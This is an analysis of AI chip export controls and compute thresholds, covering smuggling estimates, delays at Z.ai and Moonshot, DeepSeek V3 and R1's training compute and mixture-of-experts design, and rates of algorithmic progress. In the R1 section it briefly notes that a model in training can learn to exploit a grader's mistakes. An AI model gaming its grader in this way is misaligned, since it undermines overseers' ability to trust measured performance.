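The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is equivalent to around a million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. It would also be some 1,400 times the amount that the November rule lets a data center provide to Chinese customers without a license.

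Part of the evidence is public. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Most of that gap could be innocent, because China lists the country where a product was made, Taiwan lists the country it was first shipped to, and the category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. It is harder to explain why some shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per server, a price that Nanos and colleagues argue only AI servers reach. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests partly on private data that outsiders cannot check, and the firm has an interest in showing that its data is informative. But even a third of that estimate would be far more than a few isolated shipments.

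Chinese companies also used chips abroad. One source told the South China Morning Post that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had probably obtained hundreds of thousands of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. This estimate is one person's guess. It should not be added to estimates of smuggling, because some sellers may have believed the purchases were legal.

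### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The most detailed account of how the controls affect particular developers is a Reuters report published on November 26, 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect. It covers the open-weight developers Z.ai and Moonshot and relies on anonymous sources familiar with the companies. The Business Times carried it in English as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

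Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, which has about 3 trillion parameters. One person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so a gap of a year would put K4 in mid-2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a person who said that safeguards against distillation had already slowed Moonshot's work.

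The sources attribute the delays so far at least partly to blocked distillation, and only the predicted delays to the chip rule. The rule took effect on November 19 and gives existing services another 90 days, so it is unlikely to explain why a model planned for November was late. Z.ai might still have finished sooner with more chips, and earlier controls might explain why it didn't have them. The report does not discuss this possibility, and the word "partly" also allows for ordinary engineering trouble.

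The predictions are plausible because some effects of the chip rule are already visible. The Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) writes in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* that Moonshot has reportedly canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, and that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Nanos and colleagues write that banks have reportedly put loans for related data centers on hold. Sellers and lenders seem to have become cautious although BIS has not yet refused a license under the new rule.

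Moonshot is more exposed than Z.ai because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot has been renting more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but 陳 reports that computing power within China cannot make up the shortfall. The European capacity may not help for long, since the 12,000,000 TPP limit also applies there. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

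If the predictions are right, the rule gives defenders more time. A six-month delay at one of the leading open developers could roughly double the lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, provided that no other developer releases a comparable model in the meantime. But Moonshot can still publish K4 in mid-2027 without submitting it to any test.

### Whether the controls have worked

Critics argue that the controls have failed and may have helped China's AI industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, saying that they had taken away much of Nvidia's Chinese market and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter, but critics with no such interest also make this argument.

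A developer that cannot buy more chips has to find ways to do more with fewer, and can then publish the methods for everyone else to use. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on November 23 to fill the gap left by GLM-5.5, may be a newer one. Z.ai was short of computing power, so it built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and it says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

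Chinese companies that can't rely on American suppliers have more reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, and those sales fund better chips. Z.ai's data center is a small sign of this. BIS took Huawei's chips seriously enough to warn companies in May 2025 that using some of them could violate American export controls. If China makes enough good chips of its own, American licensing decisions will no longer affect it, so a control that speeds this up reduces its own future effect.

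Critics point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force. Chinese companies have kept producing competitive models at much lower cost despite four years of restrictions.

Defenders reply that those four years were not a fair trial. The 2022 rule left the H800 on sale for about a year, although it matched the H100 in everything but communication speed. The H20 was unrestricted until April 2025. Renting remained legal until November 2026, although people had long been waiting for BIS to act (The Information, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*). If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, enforcement was also poor. The government then loosened the rules twice, on the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 six months later.

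Defenders can also question what the narrowing gap proves. If Kimi K3 depended on Nvidia chips abroad, its performance is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have done without them. American developers also want efficiency, since computing power is their largest expense, and a company with better methods and plenty of chips will beat one with the same methods and few chips. Moonshot forecasts that its release interval will double, which suggests that it sees chips as a serious constraint.

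This reply rebuts the claim that chips don't matter, but it is a much weaker defense of using export controls in place of a release gate. The controls let chips through and changed direction because the government also wanted to sell American chips, keep allies on its side and bargain with Beijing, and it still has those aims. Even the strict rule of November 2026 came ten months after BIS opened the way for H200 sales, a policy it has not withdrawn. A release gate can also be weak or badly enforced, but it does not depend on a government turning down billions of dollars in sales every year.

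The November rule will provide better evidence than anything so far, because it closes the route that Moonshot relied on most. But if K4 arrives late, the cause could be the rule, the safeguards against distillation, or both, and it will be hard to tell which because the two started to take effect within months of each other.

### A limit on countries

BIS justifies the November rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, which are among the dangers that a safety evaluation before release would test for. But whether a supplier needs a license depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it uses. The rule never requires anyone to examine a model. Officials reviewing applications case by case can ask what an applicant intends to train, but they would get the answer before the model exists.

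The only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. BIS exempts them because they do not pose the same threat to national security. Exempting this whole category of software is reasonable, but it does not help identify which general-purpose models are dangerous.

A Chinese company that wants to train a harmless medical model on 1,000 rented H100s abroad exceeds the limit, so its data center needs a license, while an American company can train a far larger model without one. The January 2026 rule requires independent laboratory testing before anything is shipped to China, but the tests measure the speed of the chips, not the safety of models trained on them.

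## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, strong open models trained on restricted chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a language model trained on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. On January 20, 2025, it published R1, a version of V3 with extra training in reasoning. Both were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

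V3 and R1 are now outdated. DeepSeek's September 2026 model, V4.1-Flash, beats Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (China Economic Review, 2026). However, *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) still calls frontier models "far more capable". V3 and R1 remain useful as evidence because DeepSeek explained in detail how it trained them, so outsiders can check how much compute a strong model needed.

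### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (61 in V3). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

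When a token reaches one of these layers in V3, it has the form of a list of 7,168 numbers. A small component called the router stores a list of the same length for each of 256 experts. It multiplies the token's list by an expert's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that expert's score. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 248 do nothing. The layer's output is

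h = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

where u is the token's list on arrival, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to g₈ are weights that add up to 1 and favor the experts with higher scores. S is a shared expert, which processes every token.

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) explains why DeepSeek uses a shared expert and so many small ones. Without a shared expert, several experts would each have to learn the same common knowledge. Small experts allow more combinations. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 of the resulting 64 allows about 4.4 billion combinations with the same computation per token.

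The router in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model chooses experts again for every token in every MoE layer, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) simplifies when it describes the design as one small model for math, one for coding and so on. The paper also notes that Google had already used the design for machine translation in 2020.

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get most of the training and improve, so the router sends them even more tokens, while the rest learn almost nothing. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 instead relies mainly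 on a small correction to each expert's score, which the router uses when choosing experts but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the program lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

Training compute depends on the active parameters because an expert that doesn't process a token performs no multiplications for it, either in making the prediction or in calculating how to adjust the parameters. Each expert in V3 has about 44 million parameters, and the 256 experts in each of 58 layers account for about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A single token uses nine experts per layer, including the shared one, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the total to 37 billion.

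### How much the design saves

V3 uses about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, but its compute saving is a good deal less than eighteenfold when compared with a dense model of equal quality. That comparison is fairer than one with a dense model of 671 billion parameters, which would probably be better than V3 if trained on the same data.

Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek found that an MoE model with 16 billion total parameters matched the company's 7-billion-parameter dense model with about 40% of the compute. An early 145-billion-parameter version matched a 67-billion-parameter dense model with 28.5% of the compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a larger saving in *Towards Greater Leverage*. After training more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group, they tested their predictions on a model with 17.5 billion total parameters, 0.85 billion of them active.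 It slightly outperformed a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same trillion tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute. The saving grew as the share of active experts fell and as the training budget rose.

These results are more favorable than the earliest ones. In 2022, researchers found that the advantage of MoE models over dense ones shrank as models grew, but they had kept the amount of training data fixed. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that MoE models consistently beat dense ones when later researchers increased the data too, though the gains vary a lot from task to task.

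If savings of 2.5 to 7 times also hold at V3's scale, a dense model as good as V3 would have needed between 8 × 10²⁴ and 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the European threshold of 10²⁵, so V3 may have fallen below the threshold only because of its design. However, the largest model in Tian and colleagues' study had 28 billion parameters, so applying the study's results to V3 is a long extrapolation.

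An MoE model still has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the router may need any expert for the next token. At one byte each, DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters fill 671 gigabytes, which takes nine 80-gigabyte chips for the weights alone. DeepSeek's own service uses at least 32 chips to read prompts and 320 to generate replies. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) finds that an MoE model can be the better choice even when memory is limited. In its tests, MoE models with 1.1 billion total parameters beat a dense model of the same size at equal training compute, because they used fewer parameters per token and so could train on more tokens.

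Tokens also have to be sent to the chips that hold their experts and back again in every MoE layer. In V3's training, this communication took about as much time as the computation. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates, on pessimistic assumptions, that sending the tokens to their experts for the prediction step alone would have taken 11 of the run's 55 days, and the full exchange several times as long. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled most of this communication to happen while the chips were computing something else. They also sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

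A mixture-of-experts (MoE) design helps a developer more against a compute threshold than against an export control. It directly reduces the number of operations, which is what a threshold counts. It helps less against a limit on chips because chips running an MoE model spend more of their time waiting. The 2022 export rule also happened to restrict the speed of the links between chips, on which MoE depends heavily.

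### The arithmetic of V3

V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the standard estimate gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵.

DeepSeek's reported chip time provides a rough check on this figure. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800 hours, or about 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H800 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which puts utilization at about 17%. Epoch AI assumes a slower version of the chip and gets 23%. Both figures are low but plausible for a model that requires so much communication between chips. If the model had used every parameter for every token, each chip would have needed to run at three times its top speed.

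Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding a much larger training run. Epoch AI found no evidence of this and thought the reported numbers were "if anything high" for such a model. Anyone can verify the number of parameters from the published weights, but the number of training tokens is harder to confirm, as Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

DeepSeek also made V3 cheaper to train by doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the chips' speed. In trials on two smaller models, this changed the prediction error by less than 0.25%. Switching to 8-bit numbers changes neither a chip's TPP nor a model's FLOP count.

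The second technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model generates text. As a model generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token in every layer. With ordinary attention of the same dimensions, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Instead, it stores a compressed version with 576 numbers and does some extra arithmetic to recover the information.

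### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's figure is the chip time for one complete training run, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

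The technical report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the training of an R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3.

DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first controls. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that the two companies had about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips by early 2025 and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of the V3 run. That estimate relies on anonymous sources, and the companies also used the servers for other work.

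The $1.63 billion figure is the better guide to what a rival would need to spend to compete with DeepSeek. The smaller figure is closer to the cost of repeating the run now that DeepSeek has published the method, and it also corresponds to what a compute threshold counts.

### How reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek started from the pre-trained version of V3 and gave it math, coding and logic problems with answers that a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format, but did not grade the reasoning. It avoided using another model as the grader for these problems because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

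The training program then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the program can't use the problem to improve the model, which is one reason the method needs a strong starting model.

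*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on the AIME, an American high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra compute at run time, which a count of training FLOP does not include.

The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned again on a broader set of answers and ran another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek published the weights along with several smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

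Epoch AI first estimated that the reasoning stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, and cost around $1 million. It had to guess how many attempts the model made at each step. DeepSeek has since published the chip time and the actual number of attempts, which was far lower. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same chips for R1, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

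Training R1-Zero took less than 4% of the chip time that V3 had needed, yet the model went from failing most AIME problems to solving most of them. The gain was largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and it would not have been possible without V3's much larger training run. But as with GPT-4o and o1-high, a measure of training compute barely reflects the difference in ability.

### Where the two models fall under the thresholds

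Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Most of this was pre-training, and the reasoning stage added little. The same article gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, the closed reasoning model that R1 roughly matched. That figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 tests, and o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five.

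| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold, 10²⁵ | California and New York threshold, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Epoch AI) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| OpenAI o1 (Epoch AI, speculative) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

V3 used a third of the training compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and R1 used about 40%. If the guess for o1's training compute is right to within a factor of about three, R1 and o1 were on opposite sides of that threshold despite having nearly the same test scores. The closed model, o1, would have had the heavier duties, even though OpenAI could still monitor its users or withdraw it.

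A model trained with more compute can also be less capable. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense open-weight model, took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and did significantly worse on tests. Epoch AI attributes this to V3's newer design and perhaps to better data.

None of this means that V3 or R1 was dangerous. DeepSeek did some safety work on R1, including training a grader on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, although anyone with the model's weights can undo safety training of this kind. But if either model had been dangerous, its compute would not have triggered the European duty to test for that danger, and the duty would have applied only if the Commission had designated the model individually.

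### What DeepSeek proved about export controls

Many commentators in both countries took the two models as proof that export controls had failed. A Chinese company had nearly caught up while under restrictions, apparently with a few thousand second-rate chips. These commentators concluded that clever engineering can replace computing power.

Amodei replied that V3's cost was roughly what the usual decline in costs would predict. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which Amodei thought should halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 should have cost just under $4 million.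 DeepSeek reported $5.6 million.

The calculation depends on two guesses and an undisclosed cost. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigns for stricter controls, but others with less at stake reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. CSIS describes V3's performance for its cost as a continuation of existing trends, but says several of DeepSeek's inventions were real and new. In its view, the surprise was that a Chinese company had made them.

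The H800s are also weak evidence that strict controls fail, because the rule that allowed their sale was not strict. American officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip for China. They didn't know that Nvidia could slow down the links on a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses in it, and that the H800 would need only minor redesign. The Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), but took until October 2023 to correct it. In the meantime, the legal chips were so good that hardly anyone in China smuggled better ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint, which is evidence against the idea that engineering had made chips unimportant.

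The defense also has a weakness. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek's stock included at least 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China. Amodei takes the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. If the estimate is right, that reading is generous, because at least 10,000 chips were smuggled past the controls.

Commentators disagree on the narrower question of whether the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency. Amodei says they were not the main factor. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow links. Both may be partly right. MoE training strains the links on any cluster, and the basic MoE design predates the controls. But a company with H800s had more reason than most to reduce that strain.

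On balance, V3 is weak evidence of what a tight control could do, and the defenders of the controls have the better account of why it happened. But their account also weakens the case for using such controls in place of a release gate. Amodei writes that the controls were meant to keep the United States ahead by preventing China from getting millions of chips, and were never meant to stop it from getting "a few tens of thousands of chips". Epoch AI's 2026 article gives some support to that aim. It argues that better methods probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because the leading companies can adopt the same methods.

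Staying ahead is a different goal from that of a release gate, which is concerned with what a model can do, whoever is in the lead. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips. A control that fully succeeded on Amodei's terms would still have let DeepSeek have them, and the weights would have been just as public. Even the much tighter rule of November 2026 would only lengthen such a run from two months to four or five. If V3 was an ordinary point on a falling cost curve, the next developer to build an equally capable model would need fewer chips.

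## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute, and so the number of chips, needed to reach a given level of ability. Published estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a compute threshold could stay useful for a few years before anyone had to revise it, while at the high end it would be out of date within months.

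### How researchers measure it

Researchers fit a curve to models' release dates, training compute and test scores, then use it to estimate how much less compute is needed to reach the same score a year later.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their test score was the error a model makes in predicting standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They started from a known formula for how that error, L, falls as developers add parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Leaving out a constant for error that no model can remove, it is

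L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are numbers estimated from the data. To bring in time, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. In the formula, a 2020 model then behaves like an older model with more parameters and more training text. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth of the two factors gives the rate at which the compute requirement falls. The best estimate was that it halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. Later writers usually round this to 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 6.3.

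This figure covers pre-training only. One of the study's authors told MIT CSAIL that it does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and math. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate in any such fit.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted more came to 57-fold a year. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and several were drawn through only two models.

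As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, was trained with about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. But it generated so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run.

Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, reviewed the literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho adds that this estimate might be different on another day.

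### Why the estimates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. A follower can copy published methods and can also use distillation, in which case the stronger model's compute isn't counted. Scher included distilled models because followers do build them. Ho and colleagues estimated how much pre-training improved across the field.

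Scher's benchmarks also reflect gains that text prediction does not capture, the largest of which comes from reasoning training. Ho cites an estimate that it improved the first reasoning models' scores on some science and math tests as much as about ten times more compute would have. Part of that gain comes from extra compute at run time, so the newer models appear to need less compute than they do. Developers may also train their models to do well on the benchmarks in the index. At the other extreme, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the length of task that models from two families can complete and finds 3.5-fold a year.

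One critic replied to Scher that models such as Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for what it could do, made later models look more efficient than they were. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress but agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. He or she forecast roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of the index. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the gap between the headline numbers, and tenfold is a reasonable figure to plan with.

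If a threshold applies only in some countries, the catch-up rate is the relevant one, because developers elsewhere can use whatever the leaders have published or sold access to. If a treaty stopped everyone from training larger models, developers would have no new, stronger models to learn from, so one of the slower rates would probably fit better.

### The erosion formula

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

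C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. The time it takes to fall to some lower amount C₁ is log(C₀/C₁) ÷ log(g). The table applies this to an ability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP when a developer first reaches it, which is the California and New York threshold.

| Yearly fall (g) | Halving time | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
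| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

DeepSeek used more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train V3, so the last column describes runs that many companies can afford. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 lets a data center provide Chinese companies with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days. The compute needed for the same ability would fall to that limit after 3.4 years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, 1.6 years at a factor of 10, and 11 months at a factor of 60.

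Cheaper chips do not change these times, because a FLOP threshold counts operations regardless of their cost, but they let more developers pay for a training run. Training chips deliver about 1.3 times more performance per dollar each year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The dollar cost of a given ability therefore falls by a factor of 1.3 × g each year. With threefold progress, the cost falls a hundredfold in 3.4 years, instead of the 4.2 years it would take without cheaper chips.

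At the cost per FLOP implied by DeepSeek's figure for V3's pre-training, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year and chips improved at their usual rate, training a model of the same ability two years later would cost a little under $1 million.

The formula assumes that g is constant and that ever smaller training runs can produce the same ability. Ho and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed a gain that large between actual models, and they say they have no compelling evidence that extremely small models can be trained to match much larger ones. The table is more reliable for tenfold or hundredfold reductions in compute than for millionfold ones.

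### Who benefits from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms making training cheaper. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can train more capable models than before.

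Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effect of falling compute requirements with a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train such a model first, then the firm, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company can train models with abilities far beyond X. Image recognition has already followed this course. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

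A fixed threshold fails because of the access effect. Once training a model with a given ability takes less compute than the threshold, anyone can do it without triggering the law, no matter how far ahead the leading developers are.

The performance effect is still useful to governments. If the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, testing their models shows what everyone else will be able to build later. The leaders can also use their better models for defense, although Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

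The argument also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. This is false once a model's weights are published, because the individual can then get ability X immediately.

### Whether efficiency closes a tenfold gap

Epoch AI thinks better methods probably can't close the large gap between richer and poorer developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

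A poorer developer that tries to invent better methods faster than a richer one is at a disadvantage. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the richer company can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more.

Copying a leading developer's method takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. However, the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep working during that time.

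Distillation is the only route that clearly favors the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed severalfold, though probably less than tenfold if the model has to be good at a broad range of tasks. Epoch AI says the evidence for all this is limited. Meanwhile, the leaders' compute spending is rising. By November 2026, Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

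Another advantage for large developers may be that some improvements hardly help small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models using the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a fairly high prediction error, and only one twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower error.

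Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,400-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute as training runs get bigger. Most of the other changes they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and they credit mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of two. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the whole decade, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

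This result is extrapolated from very small experiments to the training runs of 2023, which were about 100,000 times larger than any LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. The study also leaves out everything after 2023 and does not test the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress. As evidence, Ho notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 even though training compute hardly grew.

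If Gundlach and colleagues are right, hobbyists and small laboratories have gained much less from algorithmic progress than the usual estimates imply. The finding is less reassuring about a company that can train with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it works at a larger scale than the 2023 runs in the study and so already gets most of the benefit.

### Whether limits on compute slow the research

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. In the 2025 study, Barnett examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

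Developing the improvements often took very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to pre-train V3. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no compute because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

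These totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret. Counting improvements also treats a minor adjustment as equal to the transformer. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

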